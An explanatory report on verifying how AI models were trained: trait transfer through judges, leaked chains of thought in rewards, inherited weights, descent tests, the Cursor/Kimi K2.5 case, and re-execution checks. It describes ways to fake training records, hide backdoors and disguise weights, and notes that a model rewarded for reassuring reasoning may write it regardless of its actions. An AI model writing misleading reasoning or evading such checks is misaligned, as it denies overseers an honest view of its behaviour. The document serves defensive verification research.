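Kim and Choi tested whether a judge could pass on a preference without contributing any text or token probabilities. Their students, with 1 to 2 billion weights, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer a particular animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list, and GRPO compared the scores within groups of eight. Kim and Choi then repeated the run with the same student and a judge that preferred a different animal, and measured how far the two students' preferences had moved apart after 80 updates.

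Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two that failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the preference moved significantly in the judge's direction, at a 5% false discovery rate. Six of those 17 involved only numbers, and in those six the judges differed in how much they favoured larger numbers. The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

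The shifts were small. In one of the clearer cases, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between the students by about 18%, and the animal they chose when asked hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family, but they found that judges that preferred undesirable manners, such as rudeness, could affect the students' answers. The experiment shows that a complete archive of the student's text, all of it harmless, can leave out the reason the student changed.

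### Graders that read the wrong text

Developers sometimes lose track of what their graders read. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers want to keep this text from affecting the reward, because a model rewarded for reassuring reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it is about to do.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judges that they pose no significant safety risk for this model but show "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the cases that concern graders. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the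 reward function and went unnoticed for a long time. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4 was affected as well.

A log of rollouts and scores would not have revealed the error, because the model writes its reasoning whether or not the grader reads it. Someone would have had to look at the grader's input. If 8% of inputs wrongly contained reasoning, and the error was spread evenly, a random sample of 50 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the error affected only a few kinds of task, the reviewer would have to sample from each kind.

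Before training, Anthropic also checks its environments for flaws such as rewards that do not match the instructions. It reports that these checks found numerous problems but missed some faulty environments, on which it then trained, and that it has not measured how effective the checks are. These disclosures are little evidence of how often other developers make such mistakes, because Anthropic was looking for them and chose to publish them.

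### A custody entry for feedback

| Signal | What the developer records | What a verifier can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | The rater instructions and their version, the prompts and answers shown, an anonymous code for each rater, the ratings, and the reward model's loss and weights | The training of the reward model, but not the ratings |
| AI judge | A hash of the judge's weights, its full prompt with any principles or criteria, the exact text it read, its settings and each separate score | The scores, apart from hardware noise |
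| Product signal | The version of the model that the user saw, its output, the user's action, and the rule that turned the action into a reward | The rule, but not the user's behaviour |
| Teacher | A hash of each teacher's weights, the teacher used for each question, the exact text it read, and the form of the loss | The teacher's probabilities, apart from hardware noise |

Where several signals add up to one reward, the entry also needs their weights and the training steps at which the developer changed them.

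The entry for a judge or teacher is much weaker if the developer rents the model from another company. The developer can record a version name and date but cannot hash the weights, and the provider may retire the model before a verifier wants to run it. The developer should therefore save the model's scores and probabilities, preferably with the provider's signature. A judge with open weights avoids these problems.

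### How far back the record has to go

One objection is that identifying the judge doesn't fully explain where the feedback came from. The judge is also a trained model, and its preferences came from earlier raters and judges with histories of their own.

A verifier can recompute an update without knowing how the judge that scored the student was trained. The judge's training affects the student only through the scores, which the verifier can reproduce from the judge's weights, prompt, settings and input text.

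It is harder to know what else the student might have learned. The simplest check is to ask the judge or teacher about its preferences, but Tang and colleagues found that this can mislead. They trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference either at the start or at the end. The two sets of teachers were about equally biased when tested, but those whose documents stated it at the start passed on much less of the preference. Tang and colleagues conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on also requires examining its training data.

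Kim and Choi's test can partly replace a review of the judge's training. Before training the student, they scored samples of its own writing and checked whether the judge favoured those that would move the student toward the trait. This helped predict where transfer would occur, but in one combination the judge's signal appeared only during training. A verifier can run this test only for traits it has thought of.

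Examining one generation of teachers may not be enough either. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits down chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones. The original teacher might therefore be several models back. The filter that such experiments use does not stop the trait from being passed on, though in Cloud and colleagues' version it discarded 23% to 38% of the number data.

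The experiments suggest examining judges and teachers related to the student model first. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. This is the case when a developer uses an earlier version of its own model as judge or teacher, and that developer is also the party most likely to hold the earlier version's records. With an outside judge, the developer usually lacks the records, but hidden transfer is less likely. Unrelated models are still worth examining because Tang and colleagues found exceptions.

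Each entry could therefore include a hash of the judge's or teacher's own training record, so that a verifier can follow the links backward. In principle the links lead back to human raters, static corpora and random starting weights, but in practice they end at the oldest model whose developer kept its rollouts and scores, because nobody can reconstruct deleted ones. For an older judge, the verifier can hash the weights and test the behaviour, but cannot trace where its preferences came from.

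## Training that starts from another developer's weights

A judge or teacher model influences another model only through the scores and probabilities it supplies, but starting weights have a more direct effect because training adjusts them. When a developer downloads its starting weights θ₀ instead of drawing them at random, they already carry the effects of everything the original developer did. That includes its pretraining corpus, rollouts, rewards and any older model it built on, none of which a corpus log of the new run covers.

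Suppose a company downloads a model that another firm pretrained on 15 trillion tokens without keeping a log. The company trains it on another 0.1 trillion tokens and logs all of them correctly. Its log covers about 0.7% of the final model's 15.1 trillion training tokens.

Nobody can reconstruct the missing log from the weights. The 15 trillion tokens would fill 60 terabytes at 4 bytes each, while the weights fill 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, less than a four-hundredth as much. People can sometimes extract individual passages from a model, as Barbero and colleagues did with post-training data, but they cannot extract a complete list or show that a particular document was absent.

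A data source's share of training tokens is a poor guide to how much it affects a model's behaviour. InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations were a tiny fraction of its training text, yet they helped turn a text-completion model into one that follows instructions. The 0.7% figure measures only how much of the training data a verifier could inspect.

### Four ways to build on another model

Fine-tuning trains a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, usually to change its manner or teach it a specialised task. Some methods leave almost all the inherited weights untouched. In one experiment, Morris and colleagues added 13 parameters to a model and kept its original 7.6 billion unchanged.

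Continued pretraining trains an existing model on more raw text, using the same next-token loss as ordinary pretraining. A company might train a general model on billions of tokens of court judgments. The log looks like a normal pretraining log, so a reader who didn't know about the starting weights could mistake it for a record of all the model's training.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same shape. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the old ones:

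θ = a·θ_A + (1 − a)·θ_B

With a = 0.5, the two parent models contribute equally. The developer uses no training data and runs no updates, so an accurate corpus log would be empty even though the merged model was shaped by the training of both parents.

A developer can also use distillation from outputs, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers to the developer's questions, without access to the teacher's weights. The student can start from random weights, but the teacher's training still affects it through the text. Hidden traits are less likely to pass this way than between models that share starting weights.

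### What verification schemes demand of the first checkpoint

Choi and colleagues want only one training history to fit a given model. Without a rule for choosing the starting weights, a dishonest developer can pick weights that look random but lie close to the finished model, then reach it with a short, genuine training run on harmless data. Statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out.

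Their remedy computes the starting weights from the declared dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand ),  θ₀ = G(s)

H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, to run several experiments on the same data. G is a public generator that turns the seed s into a full set of weights. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights θ₀ and the order in which training uses the data. A verifier who holds only the hashes of the documents can recompute θ₀ and compare.

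A downloaded model cannot pass this check. If the seed has 256 bits, G can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ sets of starting weights. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights has about 2 to the power of 1.12 trillion possible sets of weights, so the chance that a finished model matches G's output for some seed is effectively zero.

A downloaded model would also fail Shavit's requirement that training start from randomly initialized weights generated from a seed. This requirement keeps a developer from reporting one long run as many short ones.

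The developer might also start honestly and swap in other weights partway through. Choi and colleagues simulated this by reporting the first nine checkpoints of one run of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, followed by checkpoints from a second run. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped at the switch. The later checkpoints showed no memory of the data they had supposedly just been trained on, whereas a model in a real run forgets gradually. The team then hid the jump with fake intermediate checkpoints, made with the same averaging formula as a merge, but these failed the memory test too. The models tested were small, and the method does not detect small changes to the weights. Such changes could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

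The random start is equally important in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023), which proposes a public trust that would license training data to developers for a share of their revenue. The trust has to verify that a licensee used no other data. Because a licensee could first train on data it had scraped privately, the check begins with a statistical test that the first checkpoint is random, the kind of test that Choi and colleagues consider too loose. Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's performance with the amount of data the developer requested. A model that secretly started from weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would be far more capable than one trained from scratch on 0.1 trillion.

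| Route | What an accurate corpus log of the new run contains | Passes a seeded random-start check | What else a record needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The new examples | No | A hash of the downloaded weights |
| Continued pretraining | The new text | No | A hash of the downloaded weights |
| Merging | Nothing | No | Hashes of all the parents and the proportions of the mix |
| Distillation from outputs | The teacher's answers | Yes, if the student starts from a seed | The teacher's name and version, and the questions sent to it |

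The last row shows a gap in the random-start requirement. A developer can fully meet the requirement and still build on another firm's unlogged training by buying answers from that firm's model.

Other schemes allow training to start from existing weights. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays an outside company to train an open model further. Before the work begins, the customer publishes a specification that names the initial checkpoint, the dataset and the training procedure. Weights that the specification does not mark for training stay as they were in the initial checkpoint. A committee later repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training. In the paper's experiments, this check caught every attack tested.

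Su and colleagues can take the first checkpoint as given because the customer chose it and has no reason to deceive itself. This reasoning doesn't apply when a regulator is examining the customer, who may have a reason to deceive the regulator. If the initial checkpoint contains a backdoor, an honest provider may train it faithfully and the backdoor may survive, yet every stretch of training that is rerun as a check will match the original.

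Baker and colleagues would require organizations to explain a model's origin when they use it at large scale, as well as when they train it. In their framework, organizations that use thousands of AI chips for several months declare the weights, data and code involved, and the verifier checks that the declared models were made as their developers claim. A company serving a downloaded model to millions of people would need a training history for it, even if the company had done no training itself.

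The threshold leaves out most work on downloaded models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. At the speed Shavit assumes for an Nvidia H100 chip, the company's 0.1 trillion tokens would take about 490 chip-days, or half a day on a thousand chips. The 15 trillion tokens of the original pretraining would take about 73,000 chip-days. Shavit accepts the same gap in his own scheme, noting that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause substantial harm and that people can copy finished weights undetected.

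### Testing whether one model descends from another

If a developer claims to have started from scratch and offers no proof, a verifier can look for signs of a parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this using only a model's answers:

1. They send the same short, random prompts to the suspect model, to its suspected parent and to several unrelated control models. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to".
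2. They record the first token that each model writes.
3. They count how often the suspect agrees with the parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. They conclude that the suspect descends from the parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the suspect model gives the same token as its suspected parent on 460 of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest control on 300. The gap is about 7.4 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. The method uses stricter thresholds when there are more controls, because each added comparison is another chance for a false positive. With ten controls, the strongest comparison must have a p-value of at most 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

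Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the parent links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. Many of these models had a parent, including 383 of the 531 in the larger of two collections. Among models whose developers rarely hide a parent, a smaller share of the reported links would be correct.

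Further training can weaken the signal until the test misses it. Nikolić and colleagues expect this to be rare, because changing a model that much would cost nearly as much as training a new one. Independent models can also look related if they learned from similar data or do the same narrow job, such as medical diagnosis. Distillation might cause the same confusion, since the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. The test also needs access to the suspected parent, so it can't identify a private model as the parent if the verifier has never queried it. Nikolić and colleagues did not study developers who alter a model's answers to defeat the test.

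A verifier who has the weights can use stronger tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began from independent random starting weights. It simulates copies of each model that would be equally plausible if the two were independent, then checks whether the real pair is unusually similar. The p-values are exact whatever data either model trained on, as long as the assumptions about architecture and training hold. The test identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 open models. A verifier screening hundreds of models would still need a strict threshold, because testing 210 unrelated pairs at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms.

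Developers can disguise a model's weights by reordering or rescaling them in ways that leave its outputs unchanged but defeat a simple number-by-number comparison (*FNF*, 2026). Changing the architecture also makes many tests unusable. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, reuses the weights of Mistral-7B but has 48 layers instead of 32. *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes a second test for such cases, which compares the models' internal activity and can locate the inherited parts, but doesn't provide the exact p-values of the first.

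*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their singular values, which measure how strongly each layer's weight matrix stretches its input. Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix does not change its singular values, which makes them harder to disguise. The paper reports that this comparison separated related models from unrelated ones, and that the similarity remained after instruction tuning, compression and the removal of some weights. These changes are all much milder than a long second round of pretraining.

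The original developer's own corpus log can also help identify descendants. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which a model saw its training documents, since models tend to memorise recent documents better than earlier ones. A descendant should therefore favour documents from late in the original developer's random order, while an independently trained model should not. The test gives exact p-values and works on a model's outputs, or even on text it has already written. It needs either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of several models. A developer worried about copyright claims could disclose only part of its order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

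Some developers plant a mark before they release a model, such as a secret phrase that triggers a particular reply. How well marks survive fine-tuning depends on the method. In *PREE* (2025), fine-tuning drove the success rate of two older methods close to zero, while the paper's own marks still worked more than half the time. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their marks almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two public datasets. In both cases the marks' inventors ran the tests, and fine-tuning is again a mild challenge. A mark helps only if the original developer planted one and will tell the verifier how to trigger it.

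The tests a verifier can use therefore depend on their access to the model. *EverTracer* (2025) notes that most methods that don't rely on planted marks need the full weights or detailed output probabilities, which commercial services usually withhold.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, the code editor company whose acceptance-based rewards are described above, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* (2026), a developer known as Fynn found the connection within hours by inspecting a response from Cursor's servers that contained the internal model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot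 employees who examined the model.

Cursor confirmed the connection. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name the base next time. Moonshot said it was proud of the result and that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement through another company, Fireworks AI.

If Fynn's account is right, outsiders learned that Kimi K2.5 was the parent from a name that Cursor could easily have removed. Without it, they would have had to guess the parent and then run a test on the model's answers. That would have been hard with Cursor's model because of how much training Cursor added. In The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson says the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing. Cursor had therefore used roughly three times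 as much computing on its own training as Moonshot had used on the base. This case does not fit Nikolić and colleagues' expectation that developers rarely modify a model so heavily. Whether their test would have failed is unknown, because much of the added computing may have gone into generating rollouts, which doesn't itself change the weights.

A complete log of Cursor's own training would have covered about three-quarters of the total computing, while the log in the invented example covers 0.7% of the tokens. The figures differ partly because the cases differ and partly because one counts computing and the other counts tokens, and reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computing for each token it trains on. Neither figure measures how much of the model's behaviour came from the base model.

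When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it disclosed that the model started from the same Kimi checkpoint. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the compute. If Cursor calculated this figure the same way as the earlier one, the compute for its own training nearly doubled in two months, while the compute inherited from Kimi stayed the same.

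The origin of the base model later became a political question. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk. A corpus log of Cursor's training would not have shown which country the starting weights came from.

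### What a verifier could do about inherited weights

The strictest option is to refuse any model that did not start from a seeded random generator. The check is easy to run and gives a clear result. But the company in the example would have to do its own pretraining, which would take about 150 times as much computing as its planned run, and few companies could afford that. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch, but it is using SpaceX's computers. Refusal would therefore concentrate model-building in a few rich firms, and it would not stop anyone from distilling another model's answers. Refusal makes most sense in an agreement that limits the very largest runs, where undeclared earlier training would defeat the purpose.

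A verifier could instead trace the chain back to its root, the first model in the line, which started from random weights. The original developer would have to supply its data, settings and checkpoints, if necessary inside a sealed cluster so that the downstream company never sees them. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any stretches of training that the verifier repeats. For the 15-trillion-token model, that comes to about 950 chip-days, nearly twice as much as the company's own run. But the verifier would have to do this only once, and the result would apply to every model built on the same root.

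Records are a bigger obstacle than cost. The original developer may have deleted its checkpoints, gone out of business or be in a country where the verifier has no authority. Even a willing developer can't give an old model the full protection of Choi and colleagues' method, because that requires deriving the starting weights from a hash of the dataset before training. Merging makes the search longer because each merged model has at least two histories to trace.

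Another option is for the company to declare its root and for a verifier to test the claim. If the root is public, the verifier can download it, compare its hash with the declared one and repeat sampled stretches of the later training from there. Descent tests can look for parents that the company left out. This would have prevented the Composer 2 dispute. It would also make recalls possible, because if someone finds a backdoor in a widely used root, the declarations show which products depend on it. Nikolić and colleagues give this as one reason for their work.

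The declaration would not reveal what the root had learned. Testers can look for dangerous knowledge or odd behaviour in the root, but they find only what they think to look for. A dishonest developer could also exploit the rule by training a model on forbidden data through a second company, publishing the weights under that company's name, and then downloading and declaring them. Every hash would match, and a descent test would only confirm the declared link.

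A cut-off date would close this route for new models. The verifier would publish a list of hashes of models that were already public on that date and exempt them from tracing, while every later root model would need a full record. The list must contain hashes because a developer could otherwise claim that a new model was an old one. It should exclude private models, or developers would rush to register private checkpoints before the deadline.

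The weakness of a cut-off date is that developers can keep building on the exempt models forever. These models should matter less as newer ones overtake them, but Cursor's experience suggests that this could take a while, since the company made a second, stronger product from the same checkpoint by adding more of its own training. All descendants of the exempt models would inherit what those models learned, and that would remain unknown.

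Combining a dated list of older root models with tracing for newer ones is probably most workable, because only developers who still have time to keep records would need to do so. Tests of whether one model descends from another would help a verifier decide which claims of training from scratch to investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in stages, beginning with a request for clarification. A developer wrongly accused of hiding a parent model could provide its random seed and let the verifier repeat the first part of training. Who legally counts as a model's developer after someone modifies it is a separate question.

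## Checking a reinforcement-learning run by re-execution

A verifier who doubts a developer's account of a training run can run a sampled piece of the declared computation again and see whether it gives the declared result. This is known as re-execution. The verifier needs the training data to do it, and in reinforcement learning most of the data appears only during the run. That suggests a short argument that a chain of custody must fail here:

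1. A verifier can trust a record of training data only if the developer committed to the data before training began.
2. Rollouts cannot exist before the weights that write them.
3. A verifier therefore cannot trust any record of the rollouts that a model learned from.

The claim about rollouts is true. The claim about early commitment holds for the best-known method of checking pretraining data, so the argument depends on whether another method can work without early commitment.

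### Why proof of training data needs early commitment

Choi and colleagues use "proof of training data" to mean any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that a certain dataset produced a certain model. An honest developer should nearly always pass, and a developer who declares the wrong dataset should nearly always fail. For example, the legal-research company should nearly always fail if it secretly trained on its clients' private letters but declared a set of public court judgments.

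- Faithfulness means that the declared checkpoints really came from training on the declared data. The company violates it by inventing checkpoints and hoping that nobody repeats the training between them.
- Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a different dataset that would honestly lead to the same final weights. The company violates it by finding judgments that do lead, step by step, to the weights it got from the letters. Every stretch of training that the verifier repeated would then match.

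Repeating the whole run would take far too much computing. A government that did so routinely would need as much as all the developers it checked combined.

Choi and colleagues therefore look for a cheaper sign of faithfulness, and find one in the way models briefly memorize what they have just read. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss of W on held-out text − loss of W on d

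In GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights, M was highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on d, and then faded. An invented checkpoint lacks this pattern. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the texts, which keeps the new tests to about 1.3% of the original training compute.

The memorization test cannot find undeclared extra data, because the verifier does not know which texts to try. Choi and colleagues simulated undeclared data by adding either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code to one segment of a run. The memorization test did not detect the additions, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating it without the extra data gave clearly different weights.

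The uniqueness property requires the developer to commit to its training data early. A developer that sees the current weights before choosing the next batch may be able to pick one that pushes the weights in a direction it wants. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from the whole dataset, so the developer must settle every document before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on any of them.

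In reinforcement learning, the batch is generated after the weights exist, so the developer cannot use this defence. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol "does not apply to online or reinforcement learning". Reuel and colleagues list two related open problems in their field: verifying training data and proof of learning, which is a way of showing that someone carried out a training run.

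The memorization test would probably transfer badly too. The policy wrote the text, so it already finds the text likely before the update, and the update makes failed answers less likely, not more. The changes to the weights are also tiny. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in reinforcement-learning runs on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the weights did not change from one step to the next in the 16-bit form that the model computes with. A verifier of reinforcement learning should therefore not count on the 1.3% figure.

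### Committing one batch at a time

Choi and colleagues extend the method to a developer who receives datasets one after another and trains on each before seeing the next. The developer computes a new seed from each dataset as it arrives, and that seed fixes the order in which training uses the data. The commitment comes before training on that dataset, though long after the run began. This works only if each dataset is large enough that the developer cannot try out orderings until it finds a convenient one.

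This does not yet cover rollouts. A batch of rollouts is used for only one or a few updates, so its order matters little, but a developer who could make up its contents could still steer the weights. In reinforcement learning, the developer is supposed to generate the batch by running the policy in the environment. Once it has committed to the starting weights, prompts, environments, reward function, settings and random seeds, those commitments determine every rollout, apart from hardware noise, before any are computed. The verifier therefore does not need the rollouts in advance if it can check afterward that the declared policy and environment produced them.

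Before the run, the developer commits to everything that will stay fixed. Each step then has five parts:

1. Weights. The developer hashes the current weights and hands over the hash.
2. Draw. A random number that the developer could not predict fixes the choice of prompts and every random choice in writing the answers.
3. Generate. The policy writes its rollouts, the environment responds and the reward function scores them.
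4. Commit. The developer hashes the rollouts, tool responses and scores, and hands over the hash before any of them changes the weights.
5. Update. The training software computes the new weights, and the next step begins.

Each hash can include the one before it:

hₜ = H( hₜ₋₁ ∘ H(θₜ) ∘ H(Bₜ) )

Bₜ is the complete batch with its scores, and θₜ, H and ∘ are defined as before. If the developer alters an early batch afterward, every later hash changes. The developer hands over two or three short strings per step, which take almost no storage.

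The unpredictable number prevents the developer from privately trying many seeds and keeping the one that draws the prompts it likes. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a method for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, uses the same precaution when choosing which steps to audit. Its design takes the number from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at regular times, in the first round after the developer has sealed its records. The prototype draws its random numbers locally instead.

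Re-execution does not prove that only one set of prompts, rewards and seeds leads to the final weights. To find a second set, a developer would apparently have to guess one and test each guess with a training run. This is a plausible reason to think that the search is hopeless, but nobody has proved it. Choi and colleagues do not claim provable security for pretraining either. The reasoning also assumes that the verifier has dealt with the starting weights, since a developer who may declare any starting weights can easily get around the check.

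Real training systems do not follow the five parts in strict order, because waiting would leave expensive chips idle. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which rollouts came from weights two or more steps old. In smaller trials, a delay of up to four steps did not slow the policy's progress. Grail, a system described by Miahi and Belilovsky, keeps rollouts from several periods in a buffer and samples the fresher ones more often. A record of such a run must name the version of the weights that generated each rollout and list the rollouts used in each update.

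### Checking that the declared weights wrote a rollout

The INTELLECT-2 training run needed a way to check its rollouts because strangers generated them. The company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-weight model on mathematics and programming, and anyone with suitable hardware could join and generate answers. A dishonest contributor might run a smaller, cheaper model and claim the reward for running the real one.

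The check, called TOPLOC, uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token before it chooses the next. Different weights give different hidden states. While generating an answer, the contributor's software records a hash of these numbers every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1%. A validator later runs the finished answer through the declared weights and compares the results with the recorded hashes, which tolerate the small differences between types of chip. The validator can process the whole answer in a single pass instead of one token at a time, so checking can be up to 100 times as fast as generating. In the actual run, validators tested only a random part of what contributors submitted and usually finished within a minute.

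Matching hidden states show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated it. A contributor could generate an answer with a small model and then run the large model over it. Validators therefore also check the probability that the declared model assigned to each token. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, while text from a smaller model contains a second cluster of tokens to which the large model assigned near-zero probability. Validators also check that the contributor did not cut answers short to save compute, and that it worked on the problems assigned by a fixed seed.

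This statistical test is suited to catching a contributor who replaces the model throughout. It should be much weaker against a few substituted tokens, or against someone who generates many genuine answers and submits only the ones they prefer. Committing to the random draws in advance would limit such selection. INTELLECT-2 itself discards some answers under a declared rule, because it keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. To confirm that the developer followed such a rule, a verifier would also need a record of the discarded answers.

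The scheme in grail is similar. For each token, the contributor's software takes the 32 largest values in the hidden state, rounds them coarsely and condenses them into a 4-byte sketch, with tolerances that allow for different hardware. Validators use the sketches to reject answers from outdated or altered weights. Miahi and Belilovsky report using the scheme with 7-billion-weight models, once for mathematics and once for programming, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by about 50 percentage points. Each sketch is as large as the token itself, so sketches for the 8.2 billion tokens assumed for Sheng and colleagues' mathematics run would add another 33 gigabytes.

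The verifier also needs the exact weights that produced each answer, which means a copy for every step. A full copy of a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes, so a thousand steps would take 14 terabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky's main result would greatly reduce this storage. So few 16-bit weights change at each step that their software sends only the new values, and the recipient rebuilds the full weights bit for bit. The files averaged 108 megabytes, so a thousand would take about 108 gigabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky designed the method to save network traffic, but a developer could keep the same files as evidence.

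Both systems trust the organization that trains the model and check the people who generate answers, whereas a regulator would want to check the developer. The same checks can do this if somebody else runs the validators and the developer commits to its weights before generating answers. But neither system produces evidence that the trainer computed its updates correctly.

### Replaying the environment and the score

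A rollout generated with the right weights can still have a false score. INTELLECT-2's contributors ran the grading programs on their own machines, and the validators checked that the reported rewards fell within set limits. A wrong answer with a reported reward of 1 would pass that check. Rerunning the grading program on the saved answer would reveal the error, and takes little compute compared with generating the answer.

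Multi-step environments need a longer replay. To check Liu's record for the two toy simulators, the verifier restarts the simulator with the recorded seed, feeds in the recorded actions one by one, and compares each state, reward and end-of-attempt flag with the log. Every number must match exactly at 32-bit precision. An earlier version compared only summary statistics, so it could have accepted a log with wrong individual moves.

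Liu's log also records the hash of the weights before and after every update, so the replayed attempts and the sequence of checkpoints belong to one chain. At first, the hash of each update covered a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two identical runs produced different hashes. The corrected hash covers only the step number, the gradient and the two checkpoints.

These simulators are about as easy to replay as an environment can be, and Liu did not test whether the replay works on different hardware. Replaying software-repair tasks should be feasible, since the verifier can load the same container image and run the recorded commands, but programs that depend on the time of day or on the order in which concurrent processes run may behave differently the second time. If another model plays the user or grades the work, the verifier can check that model's output against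 its declared weights, as it would check a rollout.

### Repeating sampled updates

Once the verifier trusts the rollouts and scores, the update is an ordinary training computation. In 2026, researchers published three schemes for checking such computations, all tested on data that existed before training.

Su and colleagues compare gradients rather than weights because later operations, such as capping the size of an update, can keep a deviation from showing in the weights. To set the tolerance, they first run the declared training on several types of chip and measure how much the gradients from honest runs differ. The company doing the training keeps evidence only at the ends of stretches of up to 2,000 steps. For Qwen3, a language model, this cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000 compared with keeping evidence for every step, and the whole scheme added 14.3% to the computing, not counting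 the work of setting the tolerance. Su and colleagues also tested the scheme on vision and image-generation models.

Liu and Sharma's software records a hash after every update but repeats only a few randomly chosen steps. To compute the hash, it multiplies each block of weights by a fixed narrow matrix and hashes the result. The hash after one step must match the hash before the next, which stops the developer from swapping in other weights between steps. To alter the weights without changing the hash, a developer would have to change a great many of them, which makes the alteration easier to catch when the software repeats a step. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The practical version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the records.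 Its security depends on the developer being unable to forge or extract that program's secrets, which is a strong assumption when the developer is well funded and fully controls the machine.

Xia and colleagues require the re-executed steps to match the originals exactly. The developer trains with routines that always round the same way and saves the complete state every few steps. That state includes the optimizer's memory, the random-number generator, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule as well as the weights, because the next update depends on all of them. The auditor repeated 2,100 steps in models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and all of them matched bit for bit. The method slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13.4% to 49.9%, with the largest slowdown for the longest texts.

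Another test applied the whole procedure to a 100-step run with three planted lies: a falsely reported loss, a falsely reported update size, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten random steps, accepted the first seven, and then found a step whose reported update size was zero when the real value was about 0.085. That audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two lies caught them.

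| Part of the run | Scheme | Tested on | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Jaghouar and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion weights | Generation about 1% slower; checking up to 100 times as fast as generation |
| Rollouts | Miahi and Belilovsky | Reinforcement learning, 7 billion weights | 4 bytes per token |
| Environment | Liu | Reinforcement learning, two toy simulators | One rerun of the simulator for each attempt checked |
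| Updates | Su and colleagues | Language, vision and image models on fixed data | 14.3% more computing for a language model |
| Updates | Liu and Sharma | Pretraining, 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Updates | Xia and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, 1.5 to 14 billion weights | Training 13.4% to 49.9% slower at 7 billion weights |

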